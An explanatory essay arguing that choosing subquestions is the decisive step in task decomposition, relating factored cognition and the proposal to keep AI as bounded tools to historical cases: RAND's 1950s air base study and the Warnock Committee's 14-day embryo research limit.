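# Problem framing and the choice of subquestions as the hard step in task decomposition

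## Framing, subquestions and the argument about bounded tools

In task decomposition, someone splits a large question into smaller ones, people or machines answer those, and someone combines the answers. Engineers, courts and many AI systems work this way. The smaller questions depend on how the person writing them understands the large one.

Andreas Stuhlmüller, who founded the research organisation Ought, has given a talk about open-ended questions that machine learning might one day help people answer, such as "Should I get this medical procedure?" Suppose a woman in her sixties has a painful knee and a surgeon has offered to replace the joint. If she takes the question to be whether the operation works, she will ask how often it relieves pain, how often it goes wrong and how long the new joint lasts. If the figures are good, she will probably say yes. If she takes the question to be how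 she wants to live for the next ten years, she will ask what the knee stops her from doing, whether the operation would give that back, and who would look after her husband while she recovers. Perhaps she most misses kneeling in the garden, which many people still find hard with an artificial knee, and perhaps nobody can help her husband this winter. She then says no, or not yet. She may have believed all of this from the start, including that the operation usually works, but she would not have considered the garden or her husband if she had asked only whether it works.

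Framing means deciding what the question is, what counts as an answer and what to leave out. Decomposition means replacing one question with several smaller ones, the subquestions, and then combining their answers. The decomposer is the person or system that chooses the subquestions, and an answerer is a person or system that answers one of them. Papers on AI agents usually call the decomposer the planner and the answerer the solver or executor. In the example, the woman is the decomposer, and the answerers are the surgeon, perhaps a physiotherapist, and the woman herself. Framing and decomposition often happen together, and a list of subquestions can reveal an unstated framing. But they are different, because two people could agree that the question is how she wants to live and still write quite different lists.

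### The proposal to keep AI to tools

Some people who worry about advanced AI would rather build tools than systems that are at once general, highly capable and autonomous. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, sets out one version of this view. Aguirre would have engineers combine AI components and ordinary software into larger systems that people can monitor and understand. No single component would come close to human-level general intelligence, and humans would keep the important decisions. Aguirre also hopes that such tools could help societies think, for instance by tracing where a claim comes from or by helping groups that talk past each other understand each other's concerns. In what follows, a bounded tool is an AI system that works on a narrow task or within a small context and has no goals of its own. Aguirre would permit some systems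 more general than this.

Aguirre says the restriction would last "at least for a while", which leaves its length open. One proposal for what people would do in the meantime is the Long Reflection, which the philosopher Toby Ord described in *The Precipice* (2020) as a period in which humanity works out what kind of future is worth having before it does anything irreversible. Wei Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, thinks that more time is not enough, because people are bad at philosophy and long-horizon strategy and do not realise how bad. Dai lists tool AI among the partial solutions that people propose too optimistically. Ord, replying to Dai, regarded his own idea and Dai's as parts of the same thing. On either view, people would most want help with large questions that nobody has yet put into a workable form, such as which moral theory to act on. A bounded tool cannot take in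 a question of that size, so somebody has to break it into smaller ones first.

### Factored cognition

Ought's *Factored Cognition* gives the most developed account of how a task might be divided. In its thought experiment, you have 15 minutes at a computer to find something out, and you can hand out up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes of its own time, but you get its answer at once. You could do more this way than you could alone. Each copy can then have 100 assistants of its own, and so on. With three levels there would be 1,010,100 assistants, none of whom had worked for more than 15 minutes. Factored cognition is the idea that hard thinking can be done this way, as many small and mostly independent tasks, by contributors who do not know the big picture.

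Ought was interested in training and supervising AI. If people record their reasoning as small explicit steps, a machine can learn to imitate the steps, and a person can check them one at a time. In Ought's *Factored Cognition* tutorial, a "recipe" is a program that describes how to break a task down. This approach appeals to someone who wants to limit AI to tools, because each tool answers one small question and needs no long-term plan. The tools can deal with large questions only in combination.

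Arithmetic shows the method at its best. To multiply 47 by 36, one person can work out 47 times 30, another can work out 47 times 6, and a third can add 1,410 and 282 to get 1,692. Subtracting 47 times 4 from 47 times 40 gives 1,880 minus 188, which is also 1,692. The rules of arithmetic guarantee that every correct split gives the same product, so it doesn't matter who chooses the split, whereas different subquestions about the woman's bad knee could lead to different answers.

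A contributor who does not know how to split a question can in principle delegate that too, by first asking which approach would be best. But whoever receives this request also has only 15 minutes and sees only what the first contributor wrote down. Whether this process can produce good subquestions is an empirical question.

### The argument in premises

The doubt about bounded tools that runs through this subject can be put as five numbered statements:

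1. In strategic and moral questions, the choice of subquestions largely settles the answer.
2. Choosing the subquestions well takes general understanding, meaning broad knowledge of how the parts of a problem bear on each other and on what people care about.
3. Bounded tools lack general understanding.
4. So bounded tools cannot do the decisive step.
5. Whoever does the decisive step brings their own values into the result.

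Statement 4 follows from the three before it, but statement 5 does not depend on bounded tools. If the choice of subquestions settles the answer, and the facts alone do not dictate that choice, then something else must, and the decomposer's values are a likely candidate. This would be just as true of a highly capable general AI system or a committee of philosophers. Someone could therefore reject statement 4, holding that a modest tool can write a good list of subquestions, and still want to know whose values shaped the list.

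Premise 3 is complicated by the fact that a tool can be bounded in two ways. A program that predicts how proteins fold has narrow knowledge. A language model that receives one short question at a time may know a great deal but can't see the larger problem the question came from. Ought's imaginary assistants are bounded in the second way, since they are well educated and lack only time and context. Keep The Future Human even contains a claim that weakens premise 3, because Aguirre judges current AI systems to be reasonably capable of understanding a question and what it would take to answer it. If he is right, a tool could lack general understanding only because its designers had withheld the context.

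The argument also does not show that the proposal fails, since people could do the framing themselves and leave the rest to the tools. But the tools would then help least with framing, which is the most important part and, if Dai is right about human strategy and philosophy, also the part where people most need help.

People who make this argument often conflate three claims about framing: that it is decisive, that it is difficult, and that it needs generality. Any of these can be true without the others. If one member of a couple asks "Which beach shall we go to this summer?", the question rules out the mountains, so the framing is decisive, but it took no effort or special knowledge. Mathematicians have spent decades looking for faster ways to split up the multiplication of very large numbers, so choosing the split is difficult, but it is not decisive, because the product stays the same.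 Choosing which lines of play a chess program should examine is difficult and may well decide the game, yet it requires only knowledge of chess.

The argument about bounded tools depends on two of these claims, that framing is decisive (premise 1) and that it needs generality (premise 2). Evidence that framing is difficult, such as a record of clever people taking months over it, does not establish either claim. If a step is merely difficult, better tools may get past it without becoming more general.

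### Two sources from 1973

The idea that setting up a problem is the real work is much older than language models. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, examined it carefully in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) and then rejected its strongest form. He listed the features that make a problem well structured, including a definite test for whether a proposed solution is right, a way to represent every state that a solver might reach or consider, and an accurate account of what each move would do in the world. Hardly any problems outside a textbook have all of these. Even chess falls short, because no player can compute the best move and all must rely on a rough measure of a good position. In Simon's view, the problems people meet in the world are ill structured and become well structured only while someone prepares them for a solver.

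Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client supplies a budget and some needs, which settle very little. The architect breaks the house into a floor plan and a structure, then breaks the structure into support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and eventually gets down to the heating. Working on each part reminds the architect of requirements that nobody listed at the start, such as the lowest winter temperature. Any one part soon becomes a well-structured problem, but the house as a whole never does. Simon acknowledged that the architect may neglect how the parts affect each other, or undo an early solution later without noticing, and that some requirements may never come to mind. Some ways of dividing the task do less damage than others. The order also matters, because an architect who designs the façade before the floor plan will end up with a different kind of house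 from one who starts with the rooms. One commenter on Dai's post sees the same effect in moral reflection. A person who plans to learn many facts before settling on an ethical view has to learn them in some order, and the early ones influence everything after.

This is evidence for premise 1, though only a worked example. On premise 2, Simon offers more concrete evidence, a 1920s description by Sir Oswyn Murray of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. About fourteen departments worked on the final details. Specialists in guns, engines, torpedoes and wireless each received a task that Simon thought fairly well structured. But the Director of Naval Construction, who drew up the provisional schemes, needed a good general knowledge of all these fields, or his schemes would probably not have suited the specialists. He could get that knowledge only by staying in close touch with the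 people in charge of each field. In this case, at least, the decomposer needed broader knowledge than the answerers did.

Simon nevertheless denied that the "real" problem solving lies in structuring the problem. If it did, he argued, a person who had solved one problem of a given kind would find the next one no problem at all, since its structure would already be in place. He did accept that much of the effort goes into structuring and only a fraction into solving the structured problem. His objection counts against the idea that answering is trivial, but it counts less against premise 1, because an answerer can work hard and honestly on subquestions that have already fixed the direction of the result. The objection also depends on similar problems recurring, and large strategic and moral questions rarely do.

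Simon also saw no reason why machines couldn't solve ill-structured problems. An ordinary problem solver would need a very large memory and a mechanism that notices when something in it becomes relevant. He thought ill-structured and well-structured problems might differ only in the amount of relevant knowledge. On his account, then, general understanding is mostly a large store of knowledge and a good way of retrieving what is relevant. If he was right, premise 3 is not true of machines in general, though it holds for a tool whose makers have cut it off from that knowledge. His account also implies that framing continues throughout the work, since the architect keeps revising the problem as the house takes shape. A decomposer who writes one list of subquestions at the start and then leaves loses the chance to make such revisions.

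Berkeley professors Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber took a more pessimistic view in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called the problems of social policy "wicked" and argued that nobody can state such a problem fully without already having solutions in mind. In one of their examples, a planner who attributes poverty to a weak economy has pointed towards economic policy, while one who attributes it to a lack of skills has made schools part of the problem. On this view, defining the problem already involves choosing the kind of solution. Rittel and Webber added that solutions to wicked problems are better or worse rather than true or false, and that people judge them by their own interests and values. Statement 5 is close to this.

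They argued from examples, and they probably overstated the case. A planner who blames a lack of skills has narrowed the options, perhaps by a lot, but still has to choose between better schools, apprenticeships and paid retraining. How much a framing narrows the options probably differs from one question to another, and it takes actual cases to find out.

### Three tests

Three questions help to sort out what a given case is evidence for.

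One way to test whether framing is decisive is to change the subquestions, keep everyone's beliefs the same, and see whether the conclusion changes. The example of the woman with the bad knee passes this test by construction, because she believes the same things whichever list she writes. In real cases, however, people who reframe a question usually learn something new as well, and then nobody can say for certain how much of the changed conclusion is due to the new subquestions and how much to the new facts.

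One way to test whether framing needs generality is to ask whether someone who saw only part of the problem could have chosen the same subquestions. A clerk who had only the woman's scans and the hospital's complication rates could have listed the subquestions about whether the operation works, but could not have known to ask about her husband. Hindsight can distort this test, because almost any good subquestion looks obvious once somebody has written it down. The best evidence therefore comes from people or systems that actually saw only part of the problem.

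One test of statement 5 is to ask whether someone with other values would have chosen different subquestions. A person who cares most about being free of pain might never ask about the garden, and a person who puts family duties first might begin with the husband. But two people can also write different lists because they know different things, so the difference counts as one of values only if it remains after they share what they know.

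## How a study of air bases became a study of surprise attack

In 1951 the US Air Force asked RAND, a research organisation it funded, for help with choosing and building air bases overseas. The Air Force's main bomber, the B-47, could fly only 1,750 nautical miles and return without refuelling, and even the nearest bases in the United States were 3,300 miles from the Soviet industrial heartland. The Air Force therefore planned to keep most of its bombers at home in peacetime and move them abroad as soon as a war began. By the time Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues set out the full results in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954), the question had become how a bomber force could survive an atomic attack on its bases and still strike back.

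### From distance to survival

When the question is where to put a base, distance to the target seems to matter most. Using tanker aircraft to extend the B-47's reach to 3,600 nautical miles tripled the cost compared with bombers that needed no refuelling, and extending it to 5,200 miles multiplied the cost by ten. Bombers based near the Soviet Union could also attack more often. In *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, a memo written during the study, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) considered a force that could mount more than two and a half times as many strikes from overseas as from the United States in the same period. They added that whether this mattered depended on how the campaign would unfold over time.

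Wohlstetter and colleagues also looked at three other distances. The distance to good entry points into Soviet defences again favoured bases abroad, especially those that let bombers approach from the south in the dark. The distance to sources of supply favoured bases at home, since a wing of bombers cost over 50 per cent more to buy and maintain abroad. The distance to Soviet bombers changed the study, because bases from which American bombers could easily reach the Soviet Union were usually within easy reach of Soviet bombers too.

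Every overseas operating base in the original plan lay within range of Soviet medium bombers. About five-sixths of the overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar gave little warning. The team split the danger into smaller questions: how large an attack the Soviet Union could launch, how many attackers would get through, what would be on the base when the bombs fell, how much of it they would destroy, and how badly this would disrupt operations. Specialists could answer many of the detailed questions that followed without knowing what the study was for. One estimated that if bombs cratered 8 per cent of a runway, a small crew with little equipment would need 296 hours to repair it, and a larger, better equipped one would need 56.

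Together, the answers counted against the plan to move the bombers overseas, where a small number of atomic bombs could destroy most of them. A single Soviet strike, with 120 bombs assigned to it, could also destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers on their American bases. With enough warning, crews could fly their aircraft away and keep losses below 20 per cent. The team concluded that the best defence was to have the bombers away from their bases when the bombs arrived. Instead of being stationed overseas, bombers could land there, refuel for two or three hours and leave.

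### What the comparison showed

The team compared four ways of basing the B-47. The bombers could operate from bases near the Soviet Union, with stronger defences than the Air Force had planned, or from overseas bases further back. They could also fly from the United States and refuel on the way, in the air from tankers or on the ground at overseas bases. The team compared these options mainly by the lowest cost of destroying most of a fixed set of Soviet industrial targets in the first two months of a war. Most calculations used 100 aiming points, which covered much of Soviet steel, oil and aircraft engine production.

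The table gives the three-year cost of three of these systems at each level of Soviet attack, and the number of bombers the Air Force would have to buy to replace those lost on the ground. The low level is 30 atomic bombs aimed at the American bomber force, and the high level is 240.

| Soviet attack | Operate from overseas bases | Operate from the US, refuel in the air | Operate from the US, refuel on the ground overseas |
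|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $32.5 billion; 580 of 1,937 bombers | $40.1 billion; 22 of 1,599 | $22.4 billion; 40 of 1,270 |
| Moderate | $47.1 billion; 1,500 of 2,793 | $45.9 billion; 256 of 1,833 | $26.4 billion; 395 of 1,625 |
| High | $64.4 billion; 3,020 of 4,313 | $63.7 billion; 977 of 2,554 | $34.3 billion; 913 of 2,263 |

Overseas bases further back did worst of all, because they combined high refuelling costs with much of the same danger.

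Overseas bases are cheaper than air refuelling in the low row and slightly more expensive in the moderate row. But the rows also differ in what the planner believes about the Soviet Union, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the framing. A rough calculation comes closer. Suppose the planner expects a moderate attack but never asks what it would do to bombers on the ground. The total then omits the cost of replacing those bombers and of defending the overseas bases. Operating from overseas would appear to cost about $24 billion, and air refuelling about $43 billion. Once the planner does ask, the figures are $47.1 billion and $45.9 billion, which makes air refuelling the cheaper option.

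The same calculation also counts somewhat against the idea that framing is decisive. Refuelling on the ground was the cheapest system even if the planner ignored attacks on the bases, at about $16 billion. It needed far fewer tankers than air refuelling and avoided much of the cost of running full bases abroad. Asking about vulnerability moved the overseas system from second place to last of the three and made the case against it much more urgent, but it did not change which system was cheapest. To identify that system, the team only had to include ground refuelling among the options and count the full cost of each.

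A smaller comparison in the report is a better example of a decisive choice of question. The team calculated that if the Air Force spent more on radar, shelters and other defences for its overseas bases, the cost per bomber bought would rise by 30 per cent, but the cost per bomber that survived for combat would fall by 35 per cent. This implies that the share of bombers surviving would double. Two officials could have accepted all these figures and still made opposite decisions, because one who asked what each bomber cost would have rejected the defences, while one who asked what each surviving bomber cost would have paid for them.

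### What it took to change the question

RAND went on to teach problem formulation as a skill. In *Military Systems Analysis*, Edward Quade (1963), a RAND mathematician who had advised the team on methods, divided systems analysis into four stages: formulating the problem, gathering data, building a model and interpreting the results. Wohlstetter (1958) went further in *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, a lecture for a RAND course. He said that asking fruitful questions, designing the alternatives and interpreting the results all mattered much more than running the calculations. He thought analysts tended to forget this because the calculations took up most of their time and were the easiest part to teach.

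One of Wohlstetter's examples is the layout of air bases. The Air Force had told its contractors to put everything on a base close together, to save on roads and plumbing. This was sensible as long as nobody was likely to bomb the base. Once the Soviet Union had atomic weapons, a base built this way would be an ideal target. His general point was that "one man's means is another man's objective". The contractor had to treat a compact base as the goal to do the job, so somebody else had to ask whether bases should still be compact.

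This seems to be good but inconclusive evidence that framing needs general understanding. The contractors saw only part of the problem, but they may have known that crowded aircraft are easy to bomb and simply lacked the authority to change the specification.

The base study's figures depend on an unusual range of knowledge, covering aircraft design, construction, supply, Soviet radar and fighters, and the effects of atomic blast. Few people worked on the study directly, but Wohlstetter thanked colleagues for help with air defence, construction data and flight paths, and he also thanked officers of the Air Staff and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force. RAND later recalled that the Air Force had given it wide access to information about operations, technology, intelligence and plans. The team was in much the same position as the naval director in Simon's battleship example.

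Quade used the study as a case history in a course for military decision-makers, which he published as *Analysis for Military Decisions* (1964). In the same lectures he argued that nobody could be an expert in a field this broad, since each person knows at most one or two parts of it well. If that is right, no member of the team had all the knowledge the new question required. A small group could pool what its members knew, but unlike workers in factored cognition, they still had to talk to one another about the whole problem.

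A group choosing bombing targets had asked for a list of overseas bases. RAND's memo *A Little Answer and Some Big Questions for the Target Systems Analysis* (1952) supplies the list but warns that it is probably not the best one, because some of the bases were vulnerable and the value of the others depended partly on which targets the group chose. Even for this routine request, the warning depended on knowing more about the problem than where the bases were.

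Still, people with narrow assignments could think about vulnerability. Nearly two years before the base study appeared, RAND's own cost analysts had published *The Cost of Decreasing Vulnerability of Air Bases by Dispersal* (1952), on what it would take to spread out a wing of large B-36 bombers. A study of that kind cannot settle whether spreading bombers out is better than flying them away in time. To settle that, Wohlstetter and colleagues had to consider warning times and the Soviet bomb supply together. They found that dispersal saved many aircraft if the enemy had few bombs but very few if it had many, whereas evacuation held up much better.

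### The judgments in the new question

The team measured each system by the industrial targets it could destroy, and admitted that this was a simplification. Bombers might also have to attack Soviet airfields, or slow down an army advancing into Western Europe. Overseas bases had an advantage in slowing an army, because commanders there could adjust more easily to a fast-changing battle. A planner who cared most about protecting Western Europe could have accepted all of the team's facts and still chosen a measure more favorable to overseas bases, in which case values would have shaped the choice of question.

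The team chose which costs to include in a similar way. It counted dollars over three years, and its cost tables contain no estimate of deaths on either side. It also left out military and economic aid to allies, reasoning that this was not properly a cost of the bases. Wohlstetter openly acknowledged such limits in *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, his reply to a critic, General Dale Smith, in Air & Space Forces Magazine. He called the bases indispensable and pointed out that his earlier article had covered only their role in supporting the force meant to deter an attack, not their political and economic roles.

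Deterrence hardly entered the calculations. Wohlstetter told his students that RAND's reports usually mentioned it in the preface and seldom returned to it. To show why this mattered, he made up an example with two bomber forces. If the United States attacked first, the force based overseas would destroy three-quarters of the Soviet bombers, and the force based at home only a quarter. If the Soviet Union attacked first, it would destroy three-quarters of the overseas force, and the surviving bombers could do little in return. The home force would do nearly as much damage to Soviet cities as if it had struck first. So the overseas force was better for starting a war but worse for deterring one. The base study's assumption that the Soviet Union would strike first was partly a prediction about Soviet behaviour and partly a view about the purpose of American bombers.

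The assumption about the threat was closer to an ordinary bet about facts. The team tried several sizes of Soviet attack and wrote that nobody reliably knew what the Soviet Union would be able to do in 1956. But it always assumed that the attackers would be aircraft, which radar could detect in time for crews to escape. Two members of the team, Wohlstetter and Hoffman, had already considered ballistic missiles in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954). They concluded that the defences recommended for the 1950s would be entirely ineffective against a missile that arrived with almost no warning, and that the Soviet Union might be able to build one by the end of the decade. The team had answered its question well, but the answer would hold for only a few years.

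### How much one famous case can show

Historians have argued over how new the study was and how much it changed. Those who doubt that it was new can cite the report itself, which shows that the Air Force already had plans to evacuate bombers from its home bases and to operate its heavy bombers from the United States, sending them through overseas bases on the way. The second plan is close to what the team recommended for the B-47. According to the report, the Air Force was moving towards the recommended system while the team was writing, and recent changes in the plans were due to the growing Soviet stockpile. RAND had been briefing officers since 1953, so the study may have helped, but it is impossible to tell how much from the order of events. Its influence on RAND's own work is easier to see. The next big study, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950s and 1960s* (1956), started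 with the question of how bombers based in the United States could survive an attack, and recommended 50 measures to help them do so.

The case also became well known through selection, because people remember a changed question when it leads somewhere and forget the ones that wasted six months. Quade presumably chose the base study for his course because it made a good lesson, although RAND intended the course to cover the weaknesses and abuses of analysis as well. Institutions have their own reasons to repeat such stories. In an anniversary volume, RAND (1996) cited "early dramatic successes" as proof that the Air Force had been wise to let its researchers set their own goals. Political scientists know the general difficulty of relying on one case. Philip Green's review article *Science, Government, and the Case of RAND* (online 2011) opens by noting that a scholar who makes a narrow study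 of a single case avoids careless generalisations but risks triviality.

Calling the study a success also means only that the team reasoned carefully and persuaded people. The Soviet attack never came, so nobody found out whether the bombers would have escaped in time, or whether the original plan would have failed as badly as the team estimated.

The objection is right that one case, picked because it turned out well, can't show how often the choice of subquestions decides the result. It matters less for the comparison of costs, because anyone can redo the subtraction and see which rankings change, regardless of how the case became famous. Wohlstetter's lecture also includes a few examples that nobody would have kept as success stories. He complained that most of the analyses he had seen did not allow for the enemy adapting to American plans. In one then-recent study of bombing systems,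 the preferred system's entire lead came from the cost of defending bases on the ground, which the analysts had assumed rather than calculated. They had asked about vulnerability, but had guessed the answer that decided their result. To learn how common such cases are, someone would have to take all the studies that RAND began in, say, 1951, including the forgotten ones, and check how many conclusions would have changed with a different list of subquestions.

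## How the Warnock Committee replaced the question of when life begins

The first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which an egg and sperm meet outside the body, was born in England in July 1978. IVF often produced more embryos than doctors wanted to transfer to the womb, and scientists hoped to study the rest. In 1982 the British government asked a committee of sixteen, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, what the law should allow. The other members included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and an embryologist.

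The Warnock Committee changed its question because it thought no fact could settle the original one, whereas RAND's researchers changed theirs as they learned more about bombers and radar. Many people who gave evidence to the committee believed that everything depended on when human life begins. The committee declined to answer that question in the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), and asked instead "how it is right to treat the human embryo". A majority concluded that scientists could use embryos for research, under licence, for up to 14 days after fertilisation.

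### Why the committee dropped the old question

The committee thought the answers to when life or personhood begins were "complex amalgams of factual and moral judgements", even though the questions appear to be factual. Two embryologists could agree on the timing of every cell division and still disagree about whether a four-day-old embryo is a person, and nothing they could observe would show which of them was right. The committee therefore preferred to ask the moral question openly.

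In *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, Warnock (1985) described three wordings of the question that she and her colleagues had rejected. Some people asked when life begins, and argued that because a fertilised egg is alive, nobody should do anything with it except place it in a womb. But eggs and sperm are also alive and human, and that does not show how anyone should treat them. Others asked whether the embryo has rights. The law gave it none, so they had to mean moral rights, and asking whether an embryo has a moral right to protection is another way of asking how people ought to treat it. The third wording was whether the embryo is a person. Warnock answered that there is no set of criteria for being a person like the set there might be for telling a yellow wagtail from a grey one. She agreed with John Locke that "person" is a legal term, so to call someone a person is to say how law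 or morality should treat them.

The government had already narrowed the problem by leaving abortion out of the committee's terms of reference. The committee could therefore propose strict laws for embryos a few days old, but not for research on living foetuses from abortions, which were weeks older and came under a less formal code of practice. In a footnote, the committee called this contrast "totally illogical" and asked the government to look into it urgently.

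### How the subquestions led to 14 days

The committee then asked four smaller questions: whether the law should protect the embryo at all, whether researchers could ever set that protection aside, how long they could keep an embryo alive, and where the embryos could come from. Every member agreed that a human embryo should have a "special status" and that nobody should use one for research if animals would serve the purpose. A majority also held that progress in treating infertility had depended on embryo research and would continue to do so. They wanted a new authority to license such research and unauthorised use of an embryo to be a crime.

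Because an embryo develops continuously, the committee could find no single stage after which scientists should clearly stop their research. It still wanted a precise time limit to calm public anxiety, and the evidence it received contained several suggestions for one.

| Proposed limit | Days after fertilisation | Who favoured it, or why |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo begins to implant in the womb | 6 | Some groups that gave evidence |
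| Implantation is complete | 11 to 13 | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| Fixed limit | 14 | British Medical Association |
| Nervous system begins to develop | 17 | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| Neural tube begins to close | 22 to 23, less a few days for safety | Utilitarians, to rule out pain |
| Nervous system begins to function | Unknown, but probably much later | Utilitarians, to rule out pain |

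The committee chose 14 days because of the primitive streak, a heap of cells that appears on the fourteenth or fifteenth day at one end of the disc from which the embryo grows. Occasionally two streaks form, and identical twins cannot arise after this stage. The committee therefore took the streak to mark the start of the embryo's development as an individual.

People who accepted the same timetable of development could get very different limits from it. Those who asked when the embryo attaches to the womb would stop research after about a week, those who asked when it can no longer become twins would stop after two weeks, and those who asked when it might feel pain would stop after three weeks or more. Because none of the facts change, this is stronger evidence that the choice of subquestion decides the result than most of what the air base study offers. The effect is limited, however, since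 all of these subquestions allow some research.

Warnock rejected pain as the test for two reasons. Researchers would destroy the embryos, which is surely a harm even if the embryos feel nothing. And if pain were all that mattered, a scientist could keep embryos alive for weeks under anaesthetic, which she thought nobody would tolerate. These are good reasons not to rely on pain alone, but they don't show that the limit should be 14 days. Warnock admitted that the committee's judgment here was "not utilitarian at all, but intuitive, and, perhaps, sentimental".

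### The members who disagreed

Three members, Madeline Carriline, John Marshall and Jean Walker, accepted the change of question but wanted the law to ban all experiments on human embryos. In their formal dissent they wrote that when a person begins is a matter for moral decision, not a question of fact, and that the embryo's protection did not depend on that decision. They based its protection on its potential. An embryo in the right environment will develop into a person, they argued, whereas an egg or a sperm alone never will, even in the best environment. They thought it wrong to create something with that potential and then deliberately destroy it. Warnock disagreed because an embryo needs a womb to become a person, just as an egg needs a sperm, and she saw no general duty to provide whatever is missing.

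Four others accepted research on "spare" embryos left over from treatment, but dissented from the proposal to let scientists create embryos for research. The three who wanted a complete ban agreed with them on this point, so the majority was only nine to seven. The four thought it inconsistent to give the embryo a special status and then create one with no chance of implantation. The majority replied that a spare embryo has no future either, and that a ban on creating embryos would prevent any research on fertilisation itself, since such research sometimes produces an embryo.

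Committee members reached three different answers to the same question from the same evidence. The new wording exposed the weakness of one argument for a ban, that the embryo is alive, but the members who wanted a ban had another argument, so the framing did not settle whether to allow research at all. The phrase "special status" was loose enough that people could accept it whether they wanted to ban research, restrict it to spare embryos or let scientists create embryos for research.

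### Did the old question come back?

Some critics thought the committee had only appeared to avoid the old question. In the House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *Human Fertilisation Warnock Report* (1984), the Marquess of Reading said that the morality of experimenting on embryos depends on what an embryo is. The experiments are justified if it is not a person with a right to life, and presumably unjustified if it is. On this view, nobody can decide how to treat an embryo without first deciding whether it is a person, so the committee must have made that decision without admitting it.

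Warnock's own account gives this criticism some support. She explained that the majority were in effect saying that an embryo under 14 days old "was not a baby" and "did not count". That sounds very much like an answer to when someone begins to matter, if not to when life begins. *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (Hammond-Browning, 2015) examined the surviving submissions to the committee and identified two central ethical questions in them: when life begins "to matter morally" and whether to permit research. The committee had good reason to deny that biology alone could answer the first question, but it still needed some answer before it could choose a limit.

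*When Do People Begin?*, a Catholic critique, attacks Warnock's use of Locke and rejects the idea that personhood is a status others bestow, because somebody must already be a person to bestow it. This is a fair objection to the claim that all personhood is a matter of convention. But the committee needed only the weaker claim that disagreements about borderline cases such as embryos are at least partly about morality.

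The philosopher Michael Lockwood tried to answer the old question directly in *Warnock versus Powell (and Harradine)* (1988). He argued that potential gives rise to moral claims only when combined with identity, meaning that the individual who will later be a person already exists. In his view identity depends on brain development, so an early embryo could produce a person without there yet being anyone who would lose a future if it died. Lockwood allowed that there might be practical reasons to ban research once the nervous system begins to develop, but he also suggested that it might not be wrong to experiment on a miscarried fetus whose brain was developing but which could not survive. His argument gives a reason for treating one stage of development as more important than another, a judgment the committee had mostly left to intuition.

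R. M. Hare, a moral philosopher with broadly utilitarian views, also thought the question of personhood unhelpful and did not object to dropping it. But he distrusted appeals to moral feeling. He thought people had to test their intuitions by considering impartially how an action or a law would affect everyone concerned. By that standard, Warnock's defence of the 14-day limit was incomplete. In *Embryo experimentation*, Hare (1994) also reframed the question for lawmakers as how much weight they should give to the strongly held moral principles of people who disagree with one another. Someone could answer that without deciding how it is right to treat an embryo, since a person may think an action wrong and still oppose a law against it.

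In *The "special status" of the human embryo in the United Kingdom*, David Albert Jones argues that the embryo's special status has no evident effect on decisions about embryos in British policy, and that the phrase serves mainly to accommodate the feelings of people who object to the research. This seems too harsh a judgment of the 1984 proposals, which used the embryo's status to justify licensing and a preference for animal research. But the phrase could not settle the most contested issue, as the committee's own split shows.

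The committee's question was also less neutral than its short form suggests. In Warnock's longer version, society had to weigh the damage to the embryo against the advantages of using it. Someone who believes an embryo has the same right to life as a child would refuse to do this, just as they would refuse to weigh the benefits of a fatal experiment on a child. They could accept "How is it right to treat the embryo?" but would object to the subquestion about benefits. This supports the claim that a decomposer's values affect the result, since more information would not necessarily remove the disagreement.

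### A question that a divided society could answer

Warnock's best reply to the philosophers is that the committee, unlike them, had to recommend a law that would bind Catholics, utilitarians and everyone else. Its members found that people who disagreed about almost everything still wanted some limits, so they asked what kind of society everyone could "praise and admire", even if each person would have preferred different details. In animalresearch.info's *Law and the pursuit of knowledge*, Warnock defends the view behind this, that moral ideals grow out of particular cultures and histories and need not all be compatible. She names Hare among the philosophers who deny it.

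The philosophers Peter Singer and Deane Wells, writing at about the same time, expected committees of this kind to produce ambiguous conclusions. They proposed giving the work to ethical experts who would reason well, understand moral concepts and theories, and be able to learn the relevant facts. Warnock doubted that experts would agree with one another, and she thought nobody would give up a belief about birth or death because an expert said so. She hoped instead for a practical proposal that everyone could consent to, whatever their private reservations.

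That is a reasonable defence of changing the question, but Parliament did not consent straight away. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban experiments on IVF embryos. The bill never became law, and by 1990 opinion in Parliament had turned. Hammond-Browning, drawing on work by the sociologist Michael Mulkay, attributes this change to scientists who presented a united front while their religious opponents became more divided. If so, the scientists' campaign probably did more to win Parliament over than the wording of the question did.

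The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 put the limit into law. Around New Year 2017, Warnock noted that letting an embryo develop in the laboratory past day 14 was a crime under the Act. Strictly speaking, the Act forbids keeping an embryo once the primitive streak has appeared, which it treats as happening by the end of 14 days at the latest. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, has therefore pointed out that "primitive streak rule" would be a more accurate name for the limit.

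Many other countries adopted the same limit, and it has lasted for more than 35 years. That is weaker evidence than it seems that the committee had found a question people could answer together, because for most of that time nobody knew how to keep an embryo alive long enough for the limit to restrict research. In 2016 two research papers showed that scientists were getting close to the limit, and calls to reconsider the rule followed.

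### The rule in 2025 and 2026

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has carried out the most extensive review of the 14-day limit since it became law, drawing partly on a UK-wide public dialogue described in Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025). On 8 December 2026 the council recommended a new maximum of 30 days. Researchers who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a particular limit for each project, and the regulator would make that limit a condition of the licence. The council expects the additional research to help improve IVF, prevent miscarriages and explain disorders of development. The legal limit is still 14 days.

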